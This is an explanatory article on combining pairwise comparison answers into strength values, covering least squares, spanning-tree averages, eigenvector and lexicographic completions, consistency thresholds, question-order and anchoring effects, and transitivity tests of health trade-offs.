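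A disconnected comparison graph leaves the values undetermined, but in a connected graph the least-squares values are unique apart from the unit. Suppose two sets of values both gave the smallest sum of squares but disagreed about the ratio for some pair that the person compared. Averaging their logarithms would then give a smaller sum, because the square of the average of two different numbers is less than the average of their squares. So the two sets must agree on the ratio for every compared pair, and therefore for any two items linked by a chain of comparisons, which in a connected graph includes every pair of items.

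At the best fit, each item's value is the geometric mean of the values that its neighbours imply. B implies that A's value is 2 × 17.1 = 34.2, C implies that it is 100, and the geometric mean of the two is 58.5. Taking logarithms turns this condition into one linear equation per item, and a computer can solve these equations quickly even for the 149 teams at the Chess Olympiad.

### Averaging over spanning trees

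We can get the same values without choosing a measure of error. Each spanning tree gives one set of values, and we average the sets from all the trees. The example graph has three spanning trees. All of them include the answer about C and D, so the table leaves that answer out.

| Answers used | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–B and B–C | 20 | 10 | 1 |
| A–B and A–C | 100 | 50 | 1 |
| B–C and A–C | 100 | 10 | 1 |
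| Geometric mean | 58.5 | 17.1 | 1 |

Bozóki and Tsyganok (2017), in *The (logarithmic) least squares optimality of the arithmetic (geometric) mean*, proved that for any connected graph, the geometric mean of the values from all spanning trees is the logarithmic least-squares solution. If the answers are differences instead of ratios, the arithmetic mean over the trees is the ordinary least-squares solution.

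The proof pairs up trees so that their errors cancel. The tree that uses A–B and B–C implies that A is worth 20 C's, a fifth of the stated 100. Replacing A–B with A–C gives a tree that implies that A is worth 10 B's, five times the stated 2, so the two errors at A cancel. The remaining tree uses both answers about A, so it has no error there. The same pairing works for every item in every connected graph. The average over the trees therefore has no net error at any item, which is the condition that defines the least-squares solution.

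Bozóki and Tsyganok also compare the problem to an electric circuit in which each answer is a voltage source with the same resistance. Current flows only when the answers conflict, and the voltage drop across each answer's resistance is the amount by which that answer has to change.

Computing every tree is seldom practical. Comparing all pairs of 15 items produces 15¹³ spanning trees, or about 1.9 quadrillion, while least squares needs only 15 equations. But in a small example, the trees show how much disagreement is lost in the average, since none of the three trees above gives a value near 58.5 for A.

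### Adding an error term

The regression that Moss uses for stated ratios is the same method with a statistical model behind it. In this model, each answer is the true ratio multiplied by a random error:

stated ratio = v(i)/v(j) × e^(σε),

where ε is random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and σ measures how inconsistent the person is. Taking logarithms gives a linear regression, and its estimates are the least-squares values.

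We can use the error term to estimate how uncertain the values are. In the example, the estimated σ is 0.93, so a typical answer is off by a factor of about 2.5. The standard 95% confidence interval for A against C runs from about 0.004 to 900,000, so the estimate of 58.5 is much less precise than it looks. The interval is so wide because the person gave only one more answer than a spanning tree needs, and one conflict provides very little evidence about the size of the errors.

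With more answers, a fitted ratio can be more reliable than a direct answer about the pair. Singh and Davidov (2024), in *The analysis of paired comparison data in the presence of cyclicality*, consider a survey that asks about every pair equally often. If the answers come from one set of values plus independent errors, the estimate for each pair fitted from n items has about 2/n of the variance of the direct answers. For 15 items, the variance is about 7.5 times smaller. But if people systematically understate large ratios, as most students did in the experiment with distances, averaging won't remove the distortion.

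Squaring also gives outlying answers a lot of influence, so Moss suggests trying robust regression. One robust method minimises the sum of the absolute errors instead of the squares. With only A, B and C, this doesn't produce a single answer, because every value from 20 to 100 gives the same total error of log 5. Suppose the person also says that A is worth 4 E's and that E is worth 5 C's. Two chains then imply that A is worth 20 C's. Minimising absolute errors now gives exactly 20, with all of the error assigned to the direct answer of 100, while least squares gives 44.7. The robust value is better if the direct answer was a slip, but not if the person thought carefully about that comparison and guessed at the others.

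### Other ways to fill the gaps

The eigenvector method, which Saaty proposed for the AHP, replaces the geometric mean with something closer to an ordinary mean. It looks for values that satisfy

λ × v(i) = sum over all items j of (stated ratio of i to j) × v(j),

with the same number λ for every item. This λ is the eigenvalue that the AHP uses to measure inconsistency, and it equals the number of items, n, only if the answers multiply perfectly. When entries are missing, the method fills them with whatever numbers make λ as small as possible. This solution is also unique exactly when the graph is connected.

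A more recent alternative uses groups of three items, or triads. The inconsistency of a triad is the factor by which the direct answer and the two-step chain differ, which is 5 for A, B and C. *A lexicographically optimal completion for pairwise comparison matrices with missing entries* (Ágoston and Csató, 2023) chooses the missing entries to make the worst triad as consistent as possible, then the second worst, and so on. The result is called lexicographically optimal because the method compares lists of inconsistencies the way a dictionary orders words, by the first place where they differ.

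In their example, W is twice as good as X, X is as good as Y, Y is as good as Z, and X is 8 times as good as Z. The triad of X, Y and Z has an inconsistency of 8, whatever values fill the missing entries. Through X, W seems to be worth 2 Y's and 16 Z's, but Y and Z were judged equally good. The method sets W at 4 Y's and 8 Z's, which leaves each of the other three triads with an inconsistency of 2. The method only fills the gaps, so the stated answers still conflict, and we need least squares or the eigenvector method to compute values from the completed matrix.

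Least squares and the eigenvector method also give 4 and 8 here. These two methods always fill the gaps identically with four items or fewer, but Csató and Bozóki show that they can differ with five, even if only one entry is missing. In their example, the person hasn't compared the first item with the fifth. The chains through two of the other items each give a ratio of 1/12 (0.083), and the chain through the remaining one gives 5/7 (0.714).

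| Method | Missing ratio |
|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.1705 |
| Eigenvector | 0.1798 |
| Lexicographic | 0.244 |

The least-squares figure is the geometric mean of the three chains. The lexicographic figure is the geometric mean of only the highest and lowest, because that method depends only on the worst triads, so the agreement between two of the chains doesn't affect it. Least squares and the eigenvector method differ by about 5%, while the chains differ by a factor of nearly nine, so in this case the choice between those two methods matters much less than the conflict in the answers.

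### Separating values from cycles

Least squares also splits each answer into a part that comes from the fitted values and a part left over. *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) analyses this split with a method called HodgeRank. For A, B and C, in the leftover part, A is 1.71 times as good as C, C is 1.71 times as good as B, and B is 1.71 times as good as A. These ratios form a pure cycle, like rock, paper, scissors, so they contain no information about which item is best.

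On a logarithmic scale, the two parts are at right angles, so their squares add up to the squares of the original answers. Jiang and colleagues propose using the size of the cyclic part as a "certificate of reliability" for the ranking. If it is small, the values explain most of the answers. In the example, it makes up only about 3% of the total, even though the two figures for A against C differ by a factor of five. The share is small because the stated ratios are large, and it supports the ranking but not the precise ratios.

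HodgeRank then divides the cyclic part into inconsistency around triangles and inconsistency around longer loops that no set of triangles fills in. Suppose a person compares A with B, B with C, C with D and D with A. These comparisons form no triangles, but the four ratios can still fail to multiply to 1 around the loop. If the person compares every pair and all the triangles are consistent, then so are all the longer loops. Likewise, if every pair of currencies can be exchanged and nobody can profit by trading three in a circle, nobody can profit from a longer circle.

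Jiang and colleagues suggest that when most of the conflict is in triangles, the ranking is unreliable for items close together but can be trusted for items far apart. They imagine gourmets who disagree about how to rank hamburgers, hot dogs and pizza, and how to rank caviar, foie gras and truffles, but nearly all prefer the second group to the first. This is a reasonable guess if the conflicting triangles consist of similar items. But a triangle can also link the best item to the worst, so the triangles responsible for the conflict are worth identifying.

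We could instead look for the ranking that contradicts the fewest answers, which can differ from the least-squares ranking. Suppose someone says that A is 2 times as good as B, B is 4 times as good as C, and C is 27 times as good as A. The ratios multiply to 216 around the loop, so least squares divides each by 6. This gives A, B and C values of 2, 6 and 9, and the ranking C, B, A contradicts two of the three answers. Reversing any one answer would remove the cycle, and reversing the weakest, A over B, gives the ranking B, C, A.

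Least squares lets one very strong preference outweigh two weaker ones, which makes sense only if the numbers really measure how strong the preferences are. If we trust directions more than strengths, we should reverse as few answers as possible. *Incomplete Analytic Hierarchy Process with Minimum Weighted Ordinal Violations* (2019) does this by looking for a transitive order that satisfies the largest weighted share of the stated preferences. We can then fit strengths that respect that order. For the order B, C, A, the best fit makes B and C equal, at about 3.7 times the value of A. Least squares is easy to compute even for long lists, but finding the best order is NP-hard, which means no known method is fast for every long list.

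### When filled-in strengths overturn a stated preference

It is less surprising that least squares contradicts some answers when they form a cycle, because any ranking must. But it can also contradict a person whose preferences contain no cycle at all. Csató and Rónyai (2015), in *Incomplete Pairwise Comparison Matrices and Weighting Methods*, give an example with seven items, A to G, and eleven answers that state only a direction:

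- A is preferred to B, F and G.
- B is preferred to C and D.
- C is preferred to D and E.
- D is preferred to E and F.
- E is preferred to F and G.

Transitivity determines the order of every pair except F and G, and ranks A first. To use least squares, a researcher has to turn each preference into a number, such as "twice as good". B then scores about 3% higher than A, although the person said they prefer A to B.

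The mistake comes from treating all the preferences as equally strong. On a scale where the values average 1, B scores 1.66, F 0.55 and G 0.58. If A is twice as good as each of these, the three comparisons give it scores of 3.33, 1.10 and 1.15. Their geometric mean is 1.62, just below B's score. A falls below B because the person compared it with the two worst items, F and G, and the researcher recorded "twice as good" when the gap was probably much larger. B was preferred to C and D, which rank higher than F and G.

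With least squares, the ranking can contradict a stated preference only if there are at least seven items. The least squares ranking is the same whether the researcher codes each preference as 2 or as 9, but the choice of number can change the ranking under the eigenvector method. In an eight-item example, coding each preference as 3 puts the second item ahead of the first, by 24.42 to 24.04 out of 100, which contradicts a stated preference. Coding it as 4 puts the first item ahead, by 28.28 to 26.56. Csató and Rónyai also prove that with enough items, least squares can put the less preferred item ahead by any margin.

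The lexicographic completion avoids the problem, as Csató (2023), in *How to choose a completion method for pairwise comparison matrices*, proves for answers that have no cycles and all have the same strength, α. The argument has three steps:

1. We can fill each missing entry with α if a chain of preferences runs from one item to the other, and with 1 if there is no chain. No triad then has an inconsistency above α, so the lexicographic completion can't have one either.
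2. Suppose the person prefers X to Y, but the completed matrix gives Y a higher ratio than X against some item Z. The chain from X through Y to Z would then be more than α times the direct ratio of X to Z, which step 1 rules out.
3. X therefore does at least as well as Y against every other item, and also beats Y directly, so both least squares and the eigenvector method give X the higher value.

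This proof doesn't cover preferences of different strengths. If we only know the direction of each preference, we can rank the items by transitivity without inventing any numbers.

Reversals can also happen when people state the strengths themselves. In the best–worst method, a person picks the best and worst items, then compares them with each other and with each of the remaining items. This takes 2n − 3 answers for n items, or nine for six items. *The logarithmic least squares priorities and ordinal violations in the best-worst method* (Csató, 2023) describes a person who names A as the best of six items and F as the worst. The person says that A is twice as good as each of the others, including F, that B is 9 times as good as F, and that C, D and E are each twice as good as F. Least squares gives A a score of 26.45 out of 100 and B a score of 27.78, so B ranks first even though the person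 named A as the best.

If A is twice as good as B and B is 9 times as good as F, A should be 18 times as good as F, so an answer of twice conflicts badly with the other two. With six items and whole-number answers from 2 to 9, about 134 million sets of answers are possible, and Csató and Bozóki report that least squares produces a reversal in only 56 of them. Csató cites a simulation in which three methods designed for best–worst answers produced reversals in about 1%, 15% and 19% of cases. He also proves that least squares can't produce a reversal on this scale with up to 26 items if no stated preference is stronger than the one for the best item over the worst. Software can check this condition as the person answers. If the condition isn't met, asking about the best and worst items again is better than accepting the fitted ranking.

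### How much conflict is too much?

Saaty proposed a rule for deciding when answers are consistent enough to use. It starts from the consistency index,

CI = (λ − n)/(n − 1),

which is zero if the answers multiply perfectly. We then divide this by the random index, the average CI of matrices filled with random answers from 1/9 to 9. If the result is no more than 0.1, the answers are acceptable. In other words, they may be at most a tenth as inconsistent as random ones.

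For three items, the random index is 0.52, and the rule allows a conflict of up to a factor of about 2.6. The conflict of 5 between A, B and C gives a CI of 0.147 and a ratio of 0.28, which is above the limit of 0.1, so the person would have to revise their answers. That limit is only a convention. Moss advises respondents not to aim for consistency, because doing so would mean their errors were no longer independent.

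The rule is too lenient when answers are missing. The eigenvector method fills the gaps with the numbers that make λ smallest, so the CI assumes that the person would have given the most consistent answers possible. To correct for this, Ágoston and Csató (2021), in *Inconsistency thresholds for incomplete pairwise comparison matrices*, recalculated the random index by removing entries from random matrices and filling them in the same way. For four items, it falls from 0.884 with no missing entries to 0.583 with one and 0.306 with two. It falls almost in a straight line, and for m missing entries it is roughly

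(random index for a complete matrix) × [1 − 2m/((n − 1)(n − 2))].

With 36 answers about 15 items, 69 entries are missing. By the formula, the random index is about a quarter of its value for a complete matrix, so the usual limit would allow roughly four times too much inconsistency.

The positions of the gaps matter too. In *Refined thresholds for inconsistency* (2026), Ágoston and Csató consider a person who says that A is worth 2 B's, B is worth 4 C's, C is worth 2 D's, and A is worth 5 D's. The chain implies 16 instead of 5. The CI is 0.0284, and whether we accept the answers depends on the random index we use:

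| Random index | Value | Ratio | Accept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four items, nothing missing | 0.884 | 0.03 | Yes |
| Four items, any two entries missing | 0.306 | 0.09 | Yes |
| Four items, two missing entries with no item in common | 0.265 | 0.11 | No |

A corrected index can also reveal a problem while the person is still answering. Csató and Bozóki describe someone who compared six summer houses. The ratio stayed below 0.1 throughout with the uncorrected index, but with the corrected one it jumped at the seventh answer, when the person said that the second house was 7 times as good as the fourth. Multiplying earlier answers gives 31.5 for this pair, but the scale stopped at 9, so the person couldn't have given an answer consistent with them. A warning like this can therefore result from the scale's limit instead of a careless answer.

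A consistency threshold is no use when the compared pairs form a spanning tree, because the answers always look perfectly consistent and the formula above gives a random index of zero. Singh and Davidov use the cyclic part of the answers to test statistically whether one set of values can explain them. For n items, the number of independent checks in their test is the number of compared pairs minus (n − 1). With 15 items, someone who answers 36 different questions provides 22 checks, while someone who answers only the 14 in a spanning tree provides none.

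## When do the results depend on which questions were asked first?

Two researchers can survey the same person about the same items and get different strength values. They may have asked about different pairs, or the person's early answers may have influenced the later ones. Even if the answers are identical, some methods give different values depending on which item the researcher uses as a reference.

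### Which pairs the person compares

In the running example, A is twice as valuable as B, B is 10 times as valuable as C, and A is 100 times as valuable as C. The table shows what a researcher would infer from each pair of answers.

| Pairs asked about | Inferred ratio | Person's direct answer |
|---|---|---|
| A–B and B–C | A is worth 20 C's | 100 |
| A–B and A–C | B is worth 50 C's | 10 |
| A–C and B–C | A is worth 10 B's | 2 |

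In each row, the person compares every other item with one fixed item: B in the first row, A in the second and C in the third. *Simple comparison polling to create utility functions* warns that such surveys may give different results depending on which item is fixed.

When software sorts the items, the list's starting order affects which pairs the person compares. Merge sort splits three items into a single item and a pair. Suppose A starts on its own. The person compares B with C and then A with B, and the sort ends because A has beaten the better of the other two. The researcher infers that A is worth 20 C's. If B or C starts on its own, the person answers all three questions, and a least-squares fit values A at 58.5 C's. For this reason, the documentation for Sempere's *Utility Tools*, a package that processes results from his application, tells users to keep the list in its original order.

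The starting list can even determine the ranking if the person's preferences form a cycle. Suppose they prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. If C starts on its own, they choose A over B and then C over A, and the sort ends with the ranking C, A, B. The sort never compares B with C, the one comparison that could reveal the cycle. If A or B starts on its own, that item comes first instead.

Merge sort can't reveal cycles in the direction of preference, but it produces loops in which the strengths can conflict. With 15 items, these loops provide 14 to 31 independent checks on the ratios. Moss sees no statistical reason to prevent cycles.

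### The reference item

Sempere computes values by choosing a reference item and giving it a value of 1. For every other item, he finds all the chains of answers that lead to the reference by moving only up or only down the ranking. He multiplies the ratios along each chain and takes the geometric mean of the products. In his example, three chains value an item at 60, 20 and 25 times the reference, so its value is the cube root of 60 × 20 × 25, or about 31.

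In the running example with C as the reference, this rule gives A two chains, worth 100 and 20, and a value of 44.7. B gets 10 from its direct answer alone, because the chain through A goes up before it comes down. If A is the reference instead, B is worth 1/2 and C is worth 1/44.7, so B is worth about 22 C's.

| Method | A to B | B to C | A to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sempere's rule, reference A | 2 | 22.4 | 44.7 |
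| Sempere's rule, reference B | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| Sempere's rule, reference C | 4.5 | 10 | 44.7 |
| Least squares, any reference | 3.4 | 17.1 | 58.5 |

With B as the reference, the rule doesn't use the direct answer about A and C. In general, it doesn't use any answer that compares an item above the reference with an item below it. For the 15 research documents, Sempere chose a reference that seemed to be around the middle in value. If the reference ranks eighth, the rule can't use 7 × 7 = 49 of the 105 possible pairs.

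The rule also gives some answers very little weight. *Utility Tools* notes that some items have many more chains than others. If someone compares every pair of 15 items, only one chain links two neighbours in the ranking, but 2¹³ = 8,192 chains link the best item to the worst. The direct comparison of the best and worst items is one of those chains, so it hardly affects the result. Least squares would give it a weight of 2/15, or about 13%.

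With least squares, by contrast, fixing one item's value at 1 only sets the unit.

The choice of reference can also matter when researchers average across people. Suppose one person says A is worth 4 B's and another says B is worth 4 A's. If B is the reference, the arithmetic mean of 4 and 1/4 makes A worth 2.125 B's, but if A is the reference, the same calculation makes B worth 2.125 A's. The geometric mean makes the two items equal either way, and Sempere used it to combine the six researchers' values.

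### When early answers influence later ones

So far, we have assumed that a person would answer a question the same way wherever it appeared in the survey. But people's answers often move towards a number they have just considered, which psychologists call anchoring. In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003), 55 business students said whether they would buy each of six products at a price in dollars equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then stated the most they would pay for it. For a cordless keyboard, the fifth of students with the highest numbers offered $56 on average, and the fifth with the lowest numbers offered $16. Yet more than 95% of students valued the keyboard more than a cordless trackball.

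Ariely and colleagues call this combination of arbitrary values and sensible relations between them "coherent arbitrariness." In another experiment, 132 people said how much they would have to be paid to listen to an unpleasant sound for 10, 30 or 60 seconds. People who had first considered a payment of 50 cents asked for about 60 cents on average, while those who had first considered 10 cents asked for about 40. This gap didn't close over nine rounds, but the ratios between a person's prices for different durations were about the same in both groups.

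Anchors that raise or lower all of a person's values in proportion don't affect a survey about ratios, but a third experiment suggests that the order of the questions can change the ratios too. Ninety students named prices for longer sounds, some starting with the shortest and others with the longest. The table shows their average prices.

| Order | 100 seconds | 300 seconds | 600 seconds | Ratio of longest to shortest |
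|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest first | $3.78 | $5.56 | $7.15 | 1.9 |
| Longest first | $2.01 | $3.65 | $5.16 | 2.6 |

If we use only the first price each group gave, the ratio is $5.16 to $3.78, or 1.4. The students seem to have started from similar prices whatever the length of the sound, then adjusted up or down. These are ratios of averages, so a typical student's own ratio may differ.

The first anchor can also still affect people's answers after they have considered later ones. Ariely and colleagues had 44 students price three different sounds, considering one amount before each sound. The amounts were 10, 50 and 90 cents, in rising or falling order. For the third sound, the group that had started at 90 cents and had just considered 10 asked for 63 cents on average, while the group that had started at 10 cents and had just considered 90 asked for 45.

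Ariely and colleagues point out that a person who remembers all their earlier choices and accepts transitivity will never violate it, even if the first choice was arbitrary. Transitive answers therefore don't show that the person had any preferences before the survey began.

### How strong is anchoring?

Later experiments often found weaker effects. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012), in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, repeated the procedure and found very weak anchoring for common goods and none for lotteries. Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof (2019), in *On the effect of anchoring on valuations*, had 316 people roll a die to generate a price for a bottle of wine. They said whether they would sell at that price, then stated the lowest price they would accept. The fifth of participants with the highest rolls asked for only 7% more than the fifth with the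 lowest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In Ariely and colleagues' experiment, the top fifth valued the products at two to three times as much as the bottom fifth did.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as a failed replication. Uri, Joe and Leif (2013), in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, argue that another supposed failure produced results entirely consistent with the original study.

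The type of anchor may explain some of the difference. Maniadis and his co-authors combined 53 studies of buying and selling prices and found a moderate effect overall and larger effects when the anchor wasn't random. A broader review, *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, found that the effect remains large after correcting for publication bias but is smaller or absent when the anchor is a random number.

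In a pairwise survey, the likely anchors are a person's own earlier judgements about the same items. These are far more relevant than a die roll, so the weak effects of random numbers are only limited reassurance. The examples in the instructions can also influence answers, as they did in the study of occupational prestige. *Simple comparison polling to create utility functions* notes that the ends of a slider might also anchor people.

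### Should people try to be consistent?

Suppose the person in the running example remembers their answers and wants them to multiply correctly. They judge the first two ratios and calculate the third. They answer 20 if A–C comes last, 50 if B–C comes last, and 10 if A–B comes last. A researcher would have inferred the same figures without asking the third question, so the third answer provides no new information. But the answers look perfectly consistent, so a regression would estimate that the person makes no errors.

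Moss advises people not to aim for consistency, because deducing later answers from earlier ones makes the results depend on the order of the questions. He wants people to judge each pair independently, as far as possible, as in a psychological test, and to leave combining the answers to the statistical method.

Trying to make answers consistent can also be useful, because someone who sees that their answers imply both 20 and 100 for the same pair may realise that they overlooked something. According to *Simple comparison polling to create utility functions*, comparing items in pairs has the advantage that people can see such discrepancies and revise their answers on reflection. Sempere later suggested that people could make a first set of estimates, adjust them until they were more consistent, and only then discuss them with others.

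A researcher can use both approaches by saving the first answers before the person starts revising. The first answers can then show how much the person's judgements vary, and the revised answers show what the person thinks after noticing the conflicts.

Trying to be consistent doesn't always work, either. Sempere reports that Gavin Leech, one of the six researchers, tried especially hard to be consistent and generally succeeded. Yet one of Leech's ratios was 10 when calculated one way and 50,000 another way. By Moss's estimate, a typical answer from Leech was off by a factor of about 9, compared with 2.4 to 2.8 for the other five researchers. After Moss removed four unusual answers, Leech's figure fell to about 2.4. He seems to have kept most of his answers consistent but missed a few large conflicts, which would be easy to do with 36 answers to track.

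### Experiments with question order

Bozóki, Dezső and colleagues (2013), in *Analysis of pairwise comparison matrices*, tested three orders with 227 students. Each student compared four, six or eight summer houses by how much they liked them, and the same number of countries on an imaginary map by size. Every comparison was on a separate page, and students couldn't turn back. The orders were:

- **Sequential:** A with B, A with C, and so on until the student has compared A with everything, then B with C, and so on.
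- **Random:** the pairs appear in no particular order.
- **Balanced:** the same item comes up again as late as possible, and each item appears first and second in a pair about equally often. For six items, the first four questions are A–B, F–D, E–A and C–B. The psychologist Robert Ross proposed this order in 1934.

The order of the questions did not significantly affect how inconsistent the completed sets of answers were. For questions about six summer houses, the average inconsistency ratio was 10.8% with the sequential order, 9.5% with the random order and 10.6% with the balanced order. The type of question mattered much more. For questions about the sizes of six countries, the average was only about 0.8%.

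But this finding doesn't rule out an effect of order on the values. In the experiment with sounds, both groups asked for more money for longer sounds, so each group's prices looked reasonable. Ariely and colleagues could see the effect of order only by comparing the two groups' prices.

*Significance of the Order of Pairwise Comparisons in AHP* (2022) describes a test of another order, in which the expert roughly ranks the items, compares the best with the worst, and then works through pairs that are closer and closer together in the ranking. Each expert compared five to seven criteria in this order, in a random order and in the opposite order, then chose the set of values that seemed most adequate. Most chose the values from the order that began with the best and worst items, and these were also slightly more consistent. According to the paper, there wasn't enough data for reliable statistics.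 Each expert also went through the same pairs three times, so memory of one round could have influenced the next.

### Sequences for people who stop early

People often abandon online questionnaires, so it helps to ask the questions in an order that gives good values wherever the person stops. Szádoczki, Bozóki and colleagues (2025), in *An experimental approach*, looked for such an order using data from 301 people who had compared every pair of six colours. For every pattern of questions that connects the six colours, they computed least-squares values from only those answers and measured how close these were to the values from all 15 answers.

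With five questions, the best pattern was a star, in which the person compares one item with each of the others. At most two answers then separate any two items. If the person compared the items in a line, each with the next, five answers would separate the two ends, and the errors in all five would add up on a logarithmic scale.

Bozóki and colleagues' data on eight summer houses show the same advantage. The sequential order starts with a star, and after seven questions its values were an average distance of 0.17 from the final ones, compared with 0.23 for the balanced order. After nine questions, the average distance was 0.16 for both orders.

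With six questions, the best pattern was a ring. Adding one question to a star doesn't produce a ring, so Szádoczki and colleagues start their recommended sequence with the ring. They also consider values from only five answers "extremely unreliable". If we label the items P to U in order around the ring, the sequence is:

| Questions | Pairs |
|---|---|
| 1 to 6, in any order | P–Q, Q–R, R–S, S–T, T–U, U–P |
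| 7 to 9 | Q–T, R–U, P–S |
| 10 to 15 | P–T, S–U, R–T, Q–U, Q–S, P–R |

Questions 7 to 9 link items on opposite sides of the ring. After nine questions, the person has compared every item with three others.

Earlier simulations had led to the same sequence, which makes it less likely that the result is peculiar to colours. But the participants answered all 15 questions before the researchers deleted any answers, so the study shows which pairs are most informative, not whether asking about them in this order would change people's answers. The researchers also judged each pattern by how close it came to the values from a full survey, and those values could be distorted. The sequence treats all items alike, so a researcher who already has a rough ranking may be able to do better.

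Stopping early affects the results more for some subjects than for others. In Bozóki and colleagues' experiment, comparing six items took 15 questions. After 10 questions, the item that would finish first was already in first place 99% of the time when the items were countries and 83% of the time when they were summer houses.

### Detecting the effects of order

The next table lists some checks that researchers can add to a survey.

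| Check | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Ask a question that closes a loop | Conflicts that make the values depend on which pairs the person compares | Conflicts that the person avoids by calculating the answer |
| Recompute the values with another reference item | Dependence on the reference | Any problem with the answers themselves |
| Repeat a question later | Random errors and changes of mind | An early anchor that still affects the person |
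| Ask about a pair in reverse | A tendency to favour the item that comes first | Errors that the person repeats from memory |
| Give different people different orders | The average influence of earlier answers | The influence on any one person |

Repeating a question is more informative when more time has passed since it was first asked. Moss recommends leaving a gap between the two and accounting for the correlation between the answers in the analysis. Sempere, whose own answers about the same documents differed between two sessions, suggests having people repeat the whole exercise on another day.

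An experiment that measures the influence of earlier answers has to give every group the same pairs and change only their order. If two groups start merge sort from different lists, they may also answer different questions, so a difference in their values could come from the questions or from their order.

Ágoston and Csató also recommend monitoring consistency while the person is still answering, so that they can correct misprints immediately. In the summer-house example, the seventh answer, that house 2 was 7 times as good as house 4, triggered a warning, and Ágoston and Csató suggest that the person reconsider it.

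But the seventh answer may have triggered the warning only because it completed a loop. The person had already compared house 2 with house 1, house 1 with house 5, house 5 with house 6, and house 6 with house 4. If the seventh question, about houses 2 and 4, had come first, one of the other four answers would have completed the loop.

Csató and Bozóki give all 15 of the person's answers, so we can check which one was inconsistent with the rest. Comparing house 2 with house 4 indirectly, through each of the other four houses, gives ratios of 3.5, 5, 15 and 6. Their geometric mean is 6.3, close to the 7 the person gave as the seventh answer. The fifth answer fits much worse. The person said that house 5 was 3 times as good as house 6, but the indirect ratios are 0.71, 0.4, 1 and 1, so none of them makes house 5 better. If the person had followed the warning and changed only the seventh answer,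 they would probably have changed the wrong one.

When a loop triggers a warning, asking about every pair in the loop again is safer. The researcher can ask after some other questions and without mentioning the conflict, so that the person judges each pair afresh instead of calculating an answer that fits. Bozóki and colleagues also advise against letting software correct the answers automatically, because the corrected values may no longer reflect the person's real priorities.

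## Do inferred strengths match direct answers?

The simplest way to check a strength inferred by multiplication is to ask for it directly. After someone compares A with B and B with C, we ask them to compare A with C, then check their answer against the product of the first two strengths. Health economists have run this test since the 1990s, mostly on person trade-offs, because they often chain answers to value conditions that nobody compared directly.

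### Trade-offs between patients

Ubel, Loewenstein and colleagues (1996), in *Individual Utilities Are Inconsistent with Rationing Choices*, surveyed economics students twice. In the first survey, the students valued three states of health with a rating scale, standard gambles or a time trade-off, which asks how many healthy years are as good as a longer life in poor health. In the second, they chose which of two groups of patients to treat. The researchers set the group sizes from each student's earlier answers, so that treating either group should have seemed equally good. For example, a student whose ratings made a condition a tenth as bad as death might have to choose between curing ten people of it and saving one life.

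The choices didn't match the valuations, and the trade-offs were also inconsistent with each other. In *The person trade-off method and the transitivity principle*, Dolan and Tsuchiya (2003) report that about 75% of student respondents gave a direct answer that was less extreme (closer to one patient for one patient) than their other answers implied. Ubel and colleagues concluded that person trade-offs can't replace the established methods until researchers can make them acceptably consistent.

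Those students compared named diseases, which they may have had preconceptions about. *Lack of multiplicative transitivity in person trade-off responses* (Schwarzinger, Lanoë and colleagues, 2004) therefore described four chronic states only in the terms of a standard health questionnaire, and added a fatal one. Forty-four master's students made trade-offs for all ten pairs. The researchers kept the 39 who were willing to trade and ranked the states consistently, but none of the 39 gave answers that met even a minimum requirement for multiplicative transitivity. Neither comparing states of similar severity nor leaving out death as the reference helped. Raising the reference group from 10 people to 100 also made no difference for the 22 students who answered a second questionnaire.

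The finding that none of the 39 students passed may be less serious than it sounds. Five states contain ten sets of three, so each student had ten chances to fail, and a count of failures does not measure how far off the answers were.

### A product of averages isn't an average of products

Baron, Wu and colleagues (2001), in *Analog scale, magnitude estimation, and person trade-off as measures of health utility*, measured the size of the gap. They asked 20 people, mostly students, for plain magnitude judgements, such as how many times as bad blindness is as blindness in one eye. Converted into fractions, the average answers were:

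- One-eye blindness is 0.138 times as bad as blindness.
- Blindness is 0.174 times as bad as blindness and deafness together.
- One-eye blindness is 0.106 times as bad as blindness and deafness together.

The first two figures multiply to 0.024, less than a quarter of the direct figure.

But consistent people can produce a gap like this. Suppose one person says that A is 0.5 times as bad as B, B is 0.5 times as bad as C, and A is 0.25 times as bad as C. Another person answers 0.02, 0.02 and 0.0004 to the same questions. Each person's first two answers multiply to give the third. The average answers are 0.26, 0.26 and 0.125, but 0.26 × 0.26 is 0.068. The gap appears because the person who gives a higher answer to the first question also gives a higher answer to the second. With averages of 0.138 and 0.174, the average direct answer could be as high as 0.138 even if everyone's answers were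 consistent.

Baron and colleagues scored each person by dividing their product by their direct answer and taking the logarithm. The score is zero when the two are equal, however extreme the person's answers are. The average score was significantly below zero for the magnitude judgements and for every version of the person trade-off they tried, so the direct answers were, on average, less extreme than the products.

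The individual scores also show the size of the gap more clearly. In a later experiment with 60 students, the average score for magnitude judgements was 0.43, with the sign reversed. Baron and colleagues don't state the base of their logarithms. If it is 10, which fits the figures in a follow-up by two of them, the direct fraction was typically about 2.7 times the product for magnitude judgements and about 1.35 times the product for ratings on a scale from 0 to 100.

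### Do averages pass if individuals fail?

Dolan and Tsuchiya interviewed 130 people in York. Each person ranked five age groups, from 5-year-olds to 70-year-olds, by who should get an extra five years of life. They then made trade-offs between the ages they had ranked first, third and fifth. Half the interviews started from groups of 100 people and half from groups of 1,000.

Very few people gave a trade-off between their first- and fifth-ranked ages that was close to the product of their other two trade-offs, first against third and third against fifth. The averages came closer once Dolan and Tsuchiya had excluded everyone whose trade-off between first and fifth was not the most extreme of the three. It should be the most extreme if the first-ranked age is worth more than the third, and the third more than the fifth. The table shows how many people of the first-ranked age were as good as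 100 of the fifth-ranked age.

| Group size and question order | Direct, everyone | Product, everyone | Excluded | Direct, after exclusions | Product, after exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, extreme pair first | 43 | 33 | 31% | 33 | 33 |
| 100, extreme pair second | 31 | 34 | 10% | 28 | 35 |
| 1,000, extreme pair first | 37 | 25 | 41% | 27 | 28 |
| 1,000, extreme pair second | 36 | 24 | 28% | 25 | 24 |

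The products here were calculated for each person and then averaged, so they avoid the problem with Baron and colleagues' averages. In the top row, multiplying the two averages would have given 31.

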